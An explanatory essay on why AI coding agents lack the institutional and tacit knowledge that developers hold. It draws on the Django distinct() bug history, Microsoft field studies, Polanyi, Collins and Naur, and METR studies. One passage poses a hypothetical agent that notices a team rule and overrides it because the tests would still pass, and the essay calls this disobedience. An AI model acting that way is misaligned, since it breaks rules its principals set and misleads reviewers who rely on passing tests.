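# The gap between what AI coding agents are told and what human developers know about their organisation

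## Task context, institutional context and unstated constraints

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop to complete a task. It usually works from a few sentences typed by the person who sets the task, plus whatever it finds in the project's files. Developers who have worked on the same project for years also remember why a colleague chose one design over another and what has broken before, and they know whom to consult before a risky change. Much of this knowledge is not in the code. Without it, an agent can follow the task description exactly and still break a rule that the whole team would have insisted on but nobody thought to mention.

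### How a coding agent works

The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including supplying the model's instructions, tools, permissions and memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing material, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message, which may be a question or a report that the work is finished. The turn then ends and control returns to the user.

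The model has only its training and the prompt to work from. In Codex, the first prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user has saved, the name of the current folder, and finally the request. The agent has to call tools to fetch anything else, and what it fetches has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request. When the accumulated text passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in.

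### How a project accepts a change

A repository stores a project's files and the record of past changes to them. To change the shared code, a developer typically submits a pull request, a proposed change that others review before anyone merges it. In this code review, colleagues read the change, ask for corrections and argue about alternatives. A maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase, decides whether to merge it.

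Functional tests automatically check that code behaves as requested, but they can leave other requirements entirely unchecked. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, give the example of a project in which certain methods should pass errors up to the code that called them. Reviewers may reject a patch that handles the errors on the spot, even if it passes every test.

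Researchers mostly evaluate coding agents with tests and leave out code review. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set-up that many later benchmarks follow. It contains 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a snapshot of the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. The model's patch succeeds if it passes the tests that go with the original pull request. At least one of those tests failed before the human fix and passed after it; a median of 51 others check that older behaviour still works. In its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, OpenAI told annotators that this set-up assumes the issue is sufficiently well specified. An issue can specify the required behaviour well enough and still omit most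 of what a maintainer would care about.

### The terms

Task context is everything an agent is given or retrieves while working on one task. In SWE-bench, that means the issue, the snapshot of the code, and the results of the commands the agent runs.

Institutional context is the knowledge of reasons, habits, history and responsibilities that members of an organisation share. Some of it is written down in old tickets, review comments and chat logs, but some exists only in people's heads. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw (2026) distinguishes implicit context, which one could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which nobody has documented and which people often do not consciously articulate. She observes that the intent behind a design is often accessible "only as oral history within a project".

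An unstated constraint is a requirement that the organisation would insist on but that is missing from the task description. It may be written out in full elsewhere, such as in a review comment from six years ago, and an agent that finds the comment has brought the constraint into its task context. A clear request can still have unstated constraints. For example, a bug report can describe the wanted behaviour perfectly but omit every condition on how to achieve it. These conditions may concern design, like the rule about passing errors upwards, or conduct, such as which database to leave alone or whose approval a change needs.

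### Duplicate rows in Django

Django is an open-source Python framework for building websites, and it supports several database systems. It can generate web forms with drop-down menus whose options come from the database, and a setting called `limit_choices_to` filters those options. For years, a bug in the filter could make the same option appear more than once. An early report by mattimustang, *ForeignKey with m2m filter can duplicate foreign model entries in ModelForm/ModelChoiceField*, gives the example of a piece of equipment, "proxy1", that belonged to two groups, "Socks Proxy" and "Web Proxy". When the filter selected equipment in any of the proxy groups, the database matched proxy1 once for each group, so the menu listed it twice. Selecting one of the duplicates could raise an error.

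In *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*, Wesseling later reported the same bug in two sentences. Wesseling's patch, attached to *Ticket #11707*, added `.distinct()` to one line of Django's code. That call makes the database discard identical rows, a natural remedy for duplicates. The patch passed the tests, and the maintainer Luke Plant merged a fix based on it.

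Then, shortly before a release, urandom reported in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields* that some queries now failed. A database must compare rows to discard identical ones, but PostgreSQL, one of the systems Django supports, cannot test values of its "point" type, which stores a pair of coordinates, for equality. Katz reproduced the resulting error on a PostgreSQL mailing list, in *point types in "DISTINCT" queries*: "could not identify an equality operator for type point". Another Django developer found that the fix also broke links to records with long text fields on Oracle, a second supported database. Yu and colleagues shorten the history and mention only PostgreSQL. Plant removed the change "until a more satisfying solution can be found".

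The wait lasted nearly ten years, according to Django's mailing-list copy of Wesseling's ticket. In June 2011 Wesseling proposed a patch on Django's *Ticket #11707* that removed the duplicates in Python, after the database had returned them. A comment in the patch warned that DISTINCT in the database would not work as expected. In September a maintainer wrote that he was not particularly happy with the patch and could see no test reproducing the earlier failure. Wesseling replied that the case was hard to test. Nobody merged the patch, so the warning never reached the codebase. In June 2014 the developer Tim Graham, reviewing the ticket, wrote that he found it hard to tell from the comments what the problem had been.

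In August 2020 a contributor, Crowley Shaita, submitted a new pull request. Yu and colleagues recount that its reviewers compared three options: `distinct()` again; `dict.fromkeys()`, a Python idiom that drops repeats after the database returns the rows; and `Exists()`, which has the database check whether each candidate has at least one matching record. With `Exists()`, a candidate that matches twice is still returned only once, so no duplicates arise and the database never has to compare two rows. The reviewers chose `Exists()`, and a maintainer merged the fix on 27 October 2020.

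SWE-bench contains this issue, and Yu and colleagues gave it to Live-SWE-agent, an AI coding agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent's patch used `distinct()` and passed all of the benchmark's tests, which evidently did not cover the columns that had caused the problem. Yu and colleagues conclude that the project would not accept such a patch. No maintainer reviewed it, but the conclusion is reasonable because Django had already merged the same fix once and then removed it.

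By 2020 the reviewers had a long but scattered record to draw on, part of which concerned speed. On mattimustang's ticket, Graham had objected to applying `distinct()` where no duplicates could occur. A commenter on the Django ticket *Admin searches should use distinct, if query involves joins* had complained that `distinct()` could force the database to scan an entire table.

| What the reviewers could draw on | Where someone had recorded it |
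|---|---|
| Django had already merged `distinct()` and taken it out again | Comments on Wesseling's ticket |
| Some PostgreSQL and Oracle columns make such a query fail | The separate ticket that urandom opened |
| `distinct()` can slow down large databases | Two further tickets |
| A maintainer disliked an earlier patch that removed duplicates in Python | A chat log pasted into Wesseling's ticket |
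| Django must work on every supported database, including with field types that its users define themselves | Nowhere on the ticket as a rule; the participants took it for granted |

None of this was in the issue text. Its first sentence described the symptom, and its second referred readers to the test in an attached patch. The code was not much help either. Reverting a change restores the old lines, so the file looked as if nobody had ever tried `distinct()` there. According to a 2011 remark by Plant, other parts of Django used `distinct()` too, so anyone who went by the surrounding code could reasonably have taken it for house style. The last row of the table is the only one that an attentive reader of the repository might have worked out, since Django ships with support for both databases.

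Gemini 3 Pro may have been trained on some of these facts, since Django's tickets are public and PostgreSQL's trouble with points is general technical knowledge. But none of them were in the agent's task context, and nothing in the patch suggests that the model supplied them from memory. An agent would have even less access to the facts in a company's private tickets.

People also guessed `distinct()`, which is an ordinary first idea. Wesseling proposed it, an experienced maintainer merged it, and the person who filed a duplicate report on Django's tracker recommended it as a workaround. The reviewers in 2020 did better because earlier developers had tried it, seen it fail, and left enough of a record for someone to work out why.

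### Three failures that look alike

The same patch containing `distinct()` could have different causes. If the agent's instructions had required every query to run on all supported databases, even over columns that a database cannot compare, the agent might still have written `distinct()` because the model never connected the general rule with the line it was editing. That would be a failure to apply a known constraint. If the agent's written reasoning had instead shown that it noticed the conflict with the rule and went ahead because the tests would pass, that would be overriding a known constraint, which is a kind of disobedience. In the actual case, the instructions contained no such rule, and the most likely explanation is missing knowledge.

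Saying that an agent "knows" a constraint means here that the constraint is in the text the model is processing, or that the model can recall it from training when the task requires it. The line between knowing and not knowing is sometimes blurry. For example, a developer may state a rule at the start of a long session, but the harness may lose it when condensing the conversation, so the agent was told the rule but no longer has it when making the edit.

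One way to separate the cases is to add the constraint to the prompt and run the task again. If the violation disappears, missing knowledge probably caused it, although a reminder can also prompt a model to use something it had already learned in training. If the violation persists, something else caused it. Yu and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that violations became less common but not rare, so missing knowledge cannot account for all of them. Determining whether the agent failed to apply a rule or decided to override it requires different evidence, mainly the agent's reasoning and messages, which do not always reveal why it acted.

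The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Writing down a rule helps an agent that lacked it, but does little for an agent that had the rule and missed its relevance. An automatic check on the finished code would do more in that case. Writing the rule down helps even less when an agent sets rules aside. Permissions are a separate matter because they determine how much damage any of these failures can do. An agent with no access to a live database cannot delete it, regardless of what it was told. The subject here is missing knowledge, so disobedience and excessive permissions are discussed only where a case of either might be mistaken for missing knowledge.

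## What experienced developers know that the code does not say

The reviewers who settled the Django bug in 2020 relied mostly on a record of what earlier developers had tried. Rejected fixes are only one part of what experienced developers know about a system. They could write down some of that knowledge in a minute, but some may be impossible to record in full.

### Six kinds of knowledge

Design rationale covers the reasons for a decision and the alternatives the team rejected. It often leads to a rule against bringing back an option that failed, as with `distinct()` in Django. Engineers work out many of these reasons in conversation. *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026), a position paper on the data that coding agents need, argues that by the time a developer types a request to an agent, engineers have already had the substantive discussion, mostly without recording it. The agent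 therefore gets the outcome without the arguments that led to it.

Team conventions are shared rules about how to write and organise code. *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (Ko, DeLine and Venolia, 2007) found that some teams at Microsoft required tags or other documentation in the header of each method (a named block of code that other code can call). A change could work and still not be ready to submit because it lacked this documentation. Conventions often show in the surrounding code, but a newcomer cannot easily tell which patterns are required and which are coincidental.

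Past incidents leave odd-looking code behind. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, a developer complained that the model did not know about "this weird case of backwards compatibility", which meant keeping one specific line. Backwards compatibility means that a new version still works with data or programs made for older ones, so the line has to stay even if it looks like clutter. Ko and colleagues watched developers face a similar ambiguity when a variable held a value that looked wrong. The developers had to find out whether the original designer had foreseen the value and deliberately ignored it, or had overlooked it, because the code could look the same in both cases.

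The METR participant added that the developers knew what data the code would handle in use, while the model did not. Facts about live data, customers and deployment are about things outside the repository. Shaw relays an example from a keynote by Binns about software that measures wafers in a semiconductor factory. Binns's component collected some data only for internal use. When Binns changed what it collected, users elsewhere complained because they depended on this unpublished data. Even fixing a bug could cause problems, because users who had already compensated for it now overcompensated. Developers therefore had to consult those users before making a change, but the component's own code would not have shown that they existed.

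Sometimes the instructions include a constraint whose meaning depends on this kind of knowledge. Shaw retells an old example about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the program was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers meant physical quantities such as temperature and pressure. The programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that let in a catalyst. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, and the reactor overheated.

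Ownership and authority determine who may decide how code should behave. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) describes a Microsoft developer who traced a bug into code that he did not own. He knew that a colleague was working on a feature that touched the code, so he asked him about the reasons behind it. The developer's first fix would not work, and the colleague then realised that the problem belonged to a third developer. When the third developer returned from lunch, they discussed how the feature should behave, and he took over the bug. The constraint was that nobody should decide how that code behaved without the person responsible for it.

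People outside the development team may be the only ones who know about a company's legal and commercial promises. Suppose a sales manager has promised a large customer that an old interface will keep working until December. The code labels the interface obsolete, so a developer asked to remove obsolete code would naturally delete it. A contract may similarly require a company to keep a customer's records in one country, even though the code would run just as well if it copied them to another. On the commercial side, *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) treats product decisions and "customer signals" as constraints on how developers should write code, and tests agents on "gotcha" decisions that a new team member would miss without guidance.

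### What developers try to find out

The two classic field studies of this knowledge took place at Microsoft. LaToza and colleagues first sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen developers. They analysed 104 replies, all from software design engineers, who design features, write them and fix bugs. They then interviewed eleven developers and sent a second questionnaire to another 1,000, which drew 187 replies.

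The first questionnaire listed 19 possible problems. Respondents most often called understanding the rationale behind a piece of code a serious problem, at 66%. For understanding code that someone else had written, the figure was 56%, and for code they had written themselves a while ago, it was only 17%. On the second questionnaire, 82% agreed that it took a lot of effort to understand why code was implemented the way it was, and 73% said the same about understanding whether it was meant as a temporary workaround.

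In the same survey, 77% of respondents agreed that there was a clear distinction between their own code and their teammates' code, and 92% agreed that there was one between their team's code and other teams' code. Yet half of those who answered the first questionnaire said that understanding who "owns" a piece of code was a serious problem. Perhaps developers knew which code was theirs but not always who owned the rest. LaToza and colleagues found that personal ownership was usually tacit, and that developers distrusted written records of it because these were often out of date.

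Developers who wanted to understand code started with the code itself. They reported that 42% of the time they spent understanding code went to reading it, 20% to using a debugger, and 16% to looking at differences between versions and the comments attached to them. If that failed, they usually asked a colleague rather than looking for a document. Almost every team had a "team historian", often its lead, who had typically worked with the code longest and answered questions about it. Design documents sat on internal websites without usable search, and nobody could be sure that they still matched the code. Interviewees said documents were almost never kept up to date, but survey respondents said their teams kept about half of them current. LaToza and colleagues could not reconcile the two accounts.

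Ko and colleagues observed 17 developers at work in sessions of about 90 minutes, asking each one to narrate the work as if to a newcomer. They noted events minute by minute and sorted the information that developers sought into 21 types. Venolia (2010) later presented the counts in a talk, *The Next IDE*. Developers looked for the reason behind an implementation 18 times. They found it in five cases, put off or abandoned the search in eight, and were still looking in the other five when the observation ended. The longest of these searches took 21 minutes.

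Ko et al. recorded developers checking whether a change followed the team's conventions only six times. These searches took seven minutes on average and up to 25, and four ended without an answer. Developers who wanted to know what a change would affect got an answer all 14 times, 13 of them from colleagues. Colleagues were also the most common source of information overall, accounting for 83 of the 302 recorded uses of a source.

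Developers had difficulty learning the rationale behind code, partly because the right person to ask might be away and partly because they struggled to put complicated questions into words. When design knowledge was written down, it was scattered across documents, bug reports, emails and personal notebooks. One developer said of long design meetings that "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". Fifteen of the 17 developers deferred decisions because they lacked design knowledge.

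The studies are old, and both describe one large company. Most of LaToza and colleagues' participants had private offices and sat close to their teams, which makes it easier to ask a colleague than to write things down. Only 157 of the 1,000 people invited to their first survey replied. Most of the teams that Ko and colleagues observed were fixing bugs at the time, which probably made some questions unusually common. In a doctoral thesis, Aranda Garcia (2010) also objects that their study favours counting events over describing the context of each one. Neither group of researchers asked about contracts or legal obligations.

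Both studies mainly measured the knowledge that developers lacked, which is a more important limitation here. Ko and colleagues point out that they could not observe anyone recalling a fact from memory. If a developer remembered why a line was there, there was no search to count. In the interviews, developers could talk in detail, without notes, about their product's architecture, its history and who owned which parts, which gives some idea of how much they remembered.

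Nearly twenty years later, people who build and use coding agents describe the same problem. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an interview study, said that some knowledge "is passed down by word of mouth". The participant could ask a developer why the code was written in a certain way, but the model could not. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working with agents, also found that agents lacked tacit knowledge. It cites Rus and Lindvall for the claim that most software engineering knowledge is tacit. That claim is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the knowledge people could have written down.

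### Why the answers stay unwritten

LaToza and colleagues report that developers who tracked down the reason for some code almost never wrote it down, so the next person had to repeat the search. Even adding a comment meant checking the file out, editing it and submitting the change, which could trigger a review and a test run. Some interviewees worried that what they had learned was not authoritative enough to put in the code. Others did not want their name on a comment because colleagues would then treat them as experts.

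None of these reasons concerns whether the knowledge can be expressed. According to Venolia, recording a decision is worthwhile when it takes less effort than the future searches it would save. The writer does the work, but somebody else usually benefits, and the writer has to guess which questions others will ask. Ko and colleagues suggest recording design knowledge on demand instead of trying to record everything, since a note may go out of date before anyone reads it. Coding agents could make recording more worthwhile, because an agent that doesn't remember earlier sessions may need the same answer many times.

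Written records can also be wrong. In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) reconstructed the histories of ten bugs at Microsoft from records and interviews with 26 people. The bug database entry was wrong or misleading in seven cases. Even combined, all the electronic traces they could find, including emails and specifications, left out important details in nine of the ten. For one customer-reported bug, an automated reading of the database entry yielded 17 events, while the full investigation found 220.

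In a survey that Aranda and Venolia ran alongside the case studies, respondents said that a bug's listed owners were driving its resolution in only 34% of cases and had nothing to do with it in 11%. Only 7% of those invited answered, so the percentages are rough. The interviews are more persuasive. They revealed, for example, that teams had struggled over who was responsible for a bug, and why people had made choices that looked strange in the record. Aranda and Venolia note that open-source projects may do better because they hold more of their discussions in writing. Django's tickets, for instance, preserved enough for later reviewers to work with.

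### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, summing it up as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A physicist can write down how a cyclist must steer to stay upright at a given speed and angle of lean, but most cyclists have never seen the formula, and reading it would not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi also held that wholly explicit knowledge is impossible, because even a written rule is useless to someone who cannot interpret it or see where it applies.

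Polanyi was mainly interested in what an individual knows. The sociologist Harry Collins studies how knowledge passes between people, and he came to the subject by studying scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser. Collins describes this as more like learning a language than collecting separate pieces of information. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective knowledge.

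In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what the other person needs to know, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". People can put this knowledge into words, at least a bit at a time. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from each other was of this kind.

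Somatic tacit knowledge, according to Chicago Reference's summary of the book, covers things our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science could in principle explain it. Collective tacit knowledge depends on belonging to a social group and sharing its sense of what is appropriate. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people who will eat it. Collins sees no way to make such knowledge fully explicit by building incrementally on what we know now, but he does not rule out a breakthrough.

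He also warns that the different kinds feel the same to the person who lacks them and usually occur together. Whether the obstacle is deep or trivial, anyone who needs the knowledge has to spend time with someone who has it. So the complaint that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth does not show that it cannot be written down. In that participant's example, the developer who wrote the code could answer the question.

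### Naur's compiler

The computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main result of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone with a theory can do a thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, a programmer with the theory of a program can explain how it corresponds to the real-world activity it supports, say why each part is as it is, and find a good way to change it when new demands arise. He thinks that documents cannot fully convey these abilities.

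Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. One team, group A, had built a successful compiler. A second team, group B, wanted one for a slightly extended version of the language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. Group A gave them the annotated program, full documentation, more written discussion of the design and personal advice.

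Group B sent its design proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that the compiler's structure already provided, even though the documentation discussed them at length. Group B instead wanted to add patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. With their help, group B produced the compiler it wanted.

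The lasting damage came later, after other programmers in group B's organisation took over the compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur concludes that an essential part of any program "could not conceivably be expressed". He says that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if people still use it, and that nobody can recover the theory from documentation alone.

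The case shows that accurate documents may not be enough. Unlike the Microsoft developers who could not find out why a piece of code existed, group B had a description of the facilities, but it failed to see that they were meant for extensions like its own. A longer description might not have helped.

But the case does not show that group A's insight was impossible to put into words. Given a specific proposal, its members could say what was wrong and what to do instead, presumably in words that somebody could have written down. They could not have written out in advance the right response to every possible extension. Naur's evidence supports a limit on recording a whole ability to judge, but it is compatible with recording any particular judgement.

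Naur does not exclude more ordinary explanations. The documentation may have been too long or badly arranged. It may have described each facility without explaining how to extend the language, or group B may not have read it carefully. Separating these possibilities would require giving a similar team better documents and no personal advice, and Naur made no such comparison. Some of his experience is also second-hand, and the verdict on the compiler's later decay came through a member of the team that had designed it.

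Naur's second example, a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, suggests that experts who do not need a document are poorly placed to notice that others do. This points towards Collins's mismatched saliences. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked with the system for years and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites that used the system had documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into difficulties that the producer's programmers could easily clear up.

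Naur also argues that to modify a program well, a programmer must see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He holds that no criteria can capture such similarities, any more than they can capture the similarity between faces or tunes. Rules do not solve the problem, because applying them would require further rules, and so on without end. This is a good argument against relying on a rulebook, but it does not establish that people can pass on judgement only in person. Software now recognises faces by learning from examples, although nobody has written down adequate criteria. A collection of past proposals, with the reasons for accepting or rejecting them, might likewise teach something that a list of rules cannot.

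Some recent evidence supports Naur's view that the code is a poor substitute for the theory. Shaw reports that several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference used AI to work out a system's architecture from its code. The tools largely succeeded in recovering the modules and the dependencies between them, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that had led to that structure. This does not test Naur's claim that no written explanation could supply the theory.

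### What could be written down

The table uses Collins's division to separate different parts of each of the six kinds of knowledge. The middle column lists relational knowledge, which someone could record but often has not. The last column lists judgements that draw on collective knowledge or on what Naur calls a theory, and these may be impossible to record in full.

| Kind of knowledge | Merely unrecorded | May resist recording |
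|---|---|---|
| Design rationale | Which options the team rejected and why | Whether an old objection applies to a new proposal |
| Team conventions | Required tags, naming rules, how to handle errors | When the team would accept an exception |
| Past incidents | Which line prevents which failure | Whether a new change resembles an old failure |
| Live data, customers and deployment | Unusual records, supported machines, known users of each output | How much disruption customers will tolerate |
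| Ownership and authority | Who owns the code and who must approve changes | Which changes are important enough to raise, and whose objection counts in practice |
| Legal and commercial promises | The terms, the customer and the end date | What the customer would accept as keeping the promise |

Somatic knowledge hardly appears in the table because programming makes few demands on the body, but it can matter in the places where software runs. Shaw recalls visiting a chemical company that had moved its monitoring into a central control room. The company found it had less control than it expected, because experienced operators used to notice a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked through the plant.

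Most of the constraints in this section's examples belong in the middle column. A single sentence could have told a newcomer to keep the line for backwards compatibility, warn the users of the wafer data or leave the old interface in place until December. Better records could therefore help a lot, and one team at OpenAI has tried to put all of its knowledge into the repository.

Such records would still have gaps for reasons other than tacitness. Nobody can record a dependency that nobody has noticed, as with the users of Binns's data before they complained. People may also prefer not to write some things down, for example that the official owner of a component no longer makes the decisions. Collins would count that as relational knowledge, because only secrecy keeps it unrecorded, but a company may find secrecy harder to overcome than a missing comment.

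The entries in the last column mostly concern how existing knowledge applies to a new case. Group A's members could work this out when they reviewed a specific proposal, but the programmers who later took over the compiler had nobody to do it for them.

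## How developers acquire this knowledge and what it is worth

A developer who joins a team in its sixth year has missed the design meetings and the early failures, but over time usually learns much of what the code leaves out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, reports that junior software engineers often need weeks of onboarding before they begin to contribute economic value, and cites an estimate that onboarding can last more than a year.

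### How newcomers learn what nobody wrote down

Formal onboarding covers what the team knows to explain, such as how to run the software and where to find the documents. Newcomers learn much of the rest by asking colleagues, including the "team historian" whom LaToza and colleagues found in almost every team. But they can only ask about gaps they have noticed. They will not ask why a strange line of code is there, for example, if they do not suspect it has a purpose. Through other parts of the job, newcomers learn things they would not have thought to ask about.

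Developers acquire some of this knowledge through code review. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft employees as they reviewed code, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They had not planned to ask about learning, yet all but one of the interviewees brought it up. Developers learned about system design and team conventions from the people who reviewed their code, and reviewers learned from the changes they read. One tester read reviews to find out which parts of the system a developer has to change to build a given feature. Some developers copied the whole team on their reviews so that everyone would hear about a change before it went into the codebase.

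Only 8% of the programmers gave knowledge transfer as their main reason for reviewing code, compared with 44% for finding defects, although 38% put knowledge transfer among their top three reasons. Bacchelli and Bird found just 12 comments that were specifically about passing on knowledge, for example by pointing the author to internal documentation. That count probably misses most of the learning, because a reviewer who asks for a different variable name also teaches the author a convention. Such requests to improve the code made up 29% of the comments, twice the share that concerned defects.

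Reviewers need institutional context too. In the survey, 91% said it took longer to review files they did not know, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Interviewees found it hardest to understand the reason for a change, and 20% to 40% of the time they asked the author in person. Those conversations leave no written record for later readers. The written part of a review can be valuable, though. Bacchelli and Bird cite an earlier Microsoft study by Sutherland and Venolia that called the explanation of design rationale "the meat of the code review dialog".

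Developers on call take turns responding when the live system fails. The person on duty may have to restore a component that somebody else wrote, and can learn from doing so which parts depend on each other, which alarms are harmless and whom to contact. After a serious failure, many teams hold an incident review, where the people involved reconstruct what happened and decide what to change. A newcomer who attends can hear why the team is about to add an odd-looking line of code, but an agent that later reads the file sees the line without the explanation.

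### Knowledge held by one or two people

One manager in the survey valued code review as a way to train "backup developers" for parts of the code that only one or two experts understood. Bacchelli and Bird point out that when only one person understands the code, nobody else is qualified to review that person's changes.

A long list of contributors can hide how much a project depends on a few of them. The repositories in METR's 2025 trial of AI tools had an average of 710 contributors and 20,000 commits (saved changes), or about 28 commits per person. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that the trial's participants had made an average of about 1,500 commits each. METR had looked for active contributors, so they were bound to be above average, and a commit count is only a rough guide to what somebody knows. Still, losing a few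 of its most active contributors would probably damage a project like this more than losing hundreds of occasional ones.

When one of those people leaves, the software keeps running and passing its tests, so the loss may go unnoticed for years, as it did with Naur's compiler.

A small comparison by METR gives a rough idea of what this knowledge is worth. METR gave the same tasks to a repository's maintainers and to outsiders, who were in much the same position as a team that had lost all its maintainers at once.

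### Maintainers and contractors on the same tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* illustrates the value of institutional context with the example of a maintainer fixing a bug. The maintainer guesses the cause from past bugs, finds the right place quickly because the code is familiar, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

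The researchers took five recent issues from one of METR's repositories, all of them real work for its staff. They recorded how long the maintainers took and had outside contractors and three AI models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1, attempt the same issues. Maintainers scored the solutions as if they were reviewing pull requests. A score of 1 meant ready to merge, 0.75 mergeable despite small quibbles, 0.25 in need of minor changes first, and 0 fundamentally wrong. One issue contained two separate jobs, so there were six tasks, but METR reports contractor times for only four.

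| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that could not find a file | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| Reweight the data in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min, on a slight variant | 1 | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |
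| The other half of the divided issue | 235 min | No time reported | None | 0 |
| A further issue | 20 min | No time reported | None | 0 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, depending on the task. The four tasks took the maintainers 35 minutes in total and the contractors 356. The lowest ratio, from a statistical task, understates the gap because the contractor's solution was not ready to merge. The issue for that task had a short title and one sentence stating that the procedure did not currently reweight the runs. Presumably the maintainer already knew what the reweighting was for and where it belonged.

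The contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on each of the four tasks, whether the maintainer had needed 5 minutes or 20. This suggests that they spent most of the extra time finding their way around the repository, and that this took about as long whatever the task. If so, a contractor who stayed for a month would not need that time on every task, and the ratio of contractor to maintainer time would be much smaller for a long project. Four timings are too few to establish either this or a general rule that outsiders are 5 to 18 times slower.

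Some of the extra time was due to unfamiliarity with general tools rather than missing institutional context. For example, some contractors did not know what DVC was, although it is a publicly available tool for managing data. The models fell short of the maintainers for partly different reasons. They knew the tools and techniques but seemed to struggle with the wider context of the codebase.

METR also used the timings to compare the agents with the contractors and the maintainers. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, as timed on humans, that the model completes half the time. The models' success on the internal issues was reasonably consistent with the contractors' times, but the maintainers' times predicted it poorly. For example, the maintainer finished the task of writing comments in five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 runs. The comparison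 concerns how likely the agents were to succeed, not how fast they worked.

However, o1's results match the contractors' times only loosely. On METR's other tasks, which required little context, o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should have failed more often than not on tasks that took contractors 69 and 81 minutes. It did well on both. Maintainers' times did not predict its results well either, since it scored zero on both 20-minute tasks. The sample supports only the conclusion that, in one research codebase, familiarity saved people a great deal of time on short jobs and the agents of 2024 lacked some of that advantage. It cannot show how much of the difference better written instructions would have removed.

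Maintainers were also better at judging the solutions. They took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each one, while contractors took 8. Maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. The maintainers may simply have understood the code better, but their agreement also fits Collins's view that people learn what is acceptable by belonging to a group. METR has since asked maintainers to judge agents' pull requests on other projects.

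### METR's 2025 productivity trial

METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools helped developers who already had the context. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers described the tasks before this decision, so they could not appear more productive by dividing the work into smaller pieces. They sent their changes through the project's usual review and reported how long they had spent, including on corrections. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

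METR wanted to estimate the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder. METR adjusted for difficulty using developers' forecasts, made before the coin flip, of how long each task would take. After this adjustment, tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI. Developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed they had saved 20%.

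METR investigated 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, two of which relate to institutional context. One was that the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. Before starting a task, they rated their experience with that type of work from 1 to 5, and the slowdown was larger on tasks rated above 3. METR calls this moderate evidence. It collected the ratings only for the later half of the tasks, and the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Developers also said that AI helped most with unfamiliar work. One said that Cursor had found a useful test function in the project that the developer "didn't even know existed", so a tool could sometimes fill gaps in an insider's knowledge.

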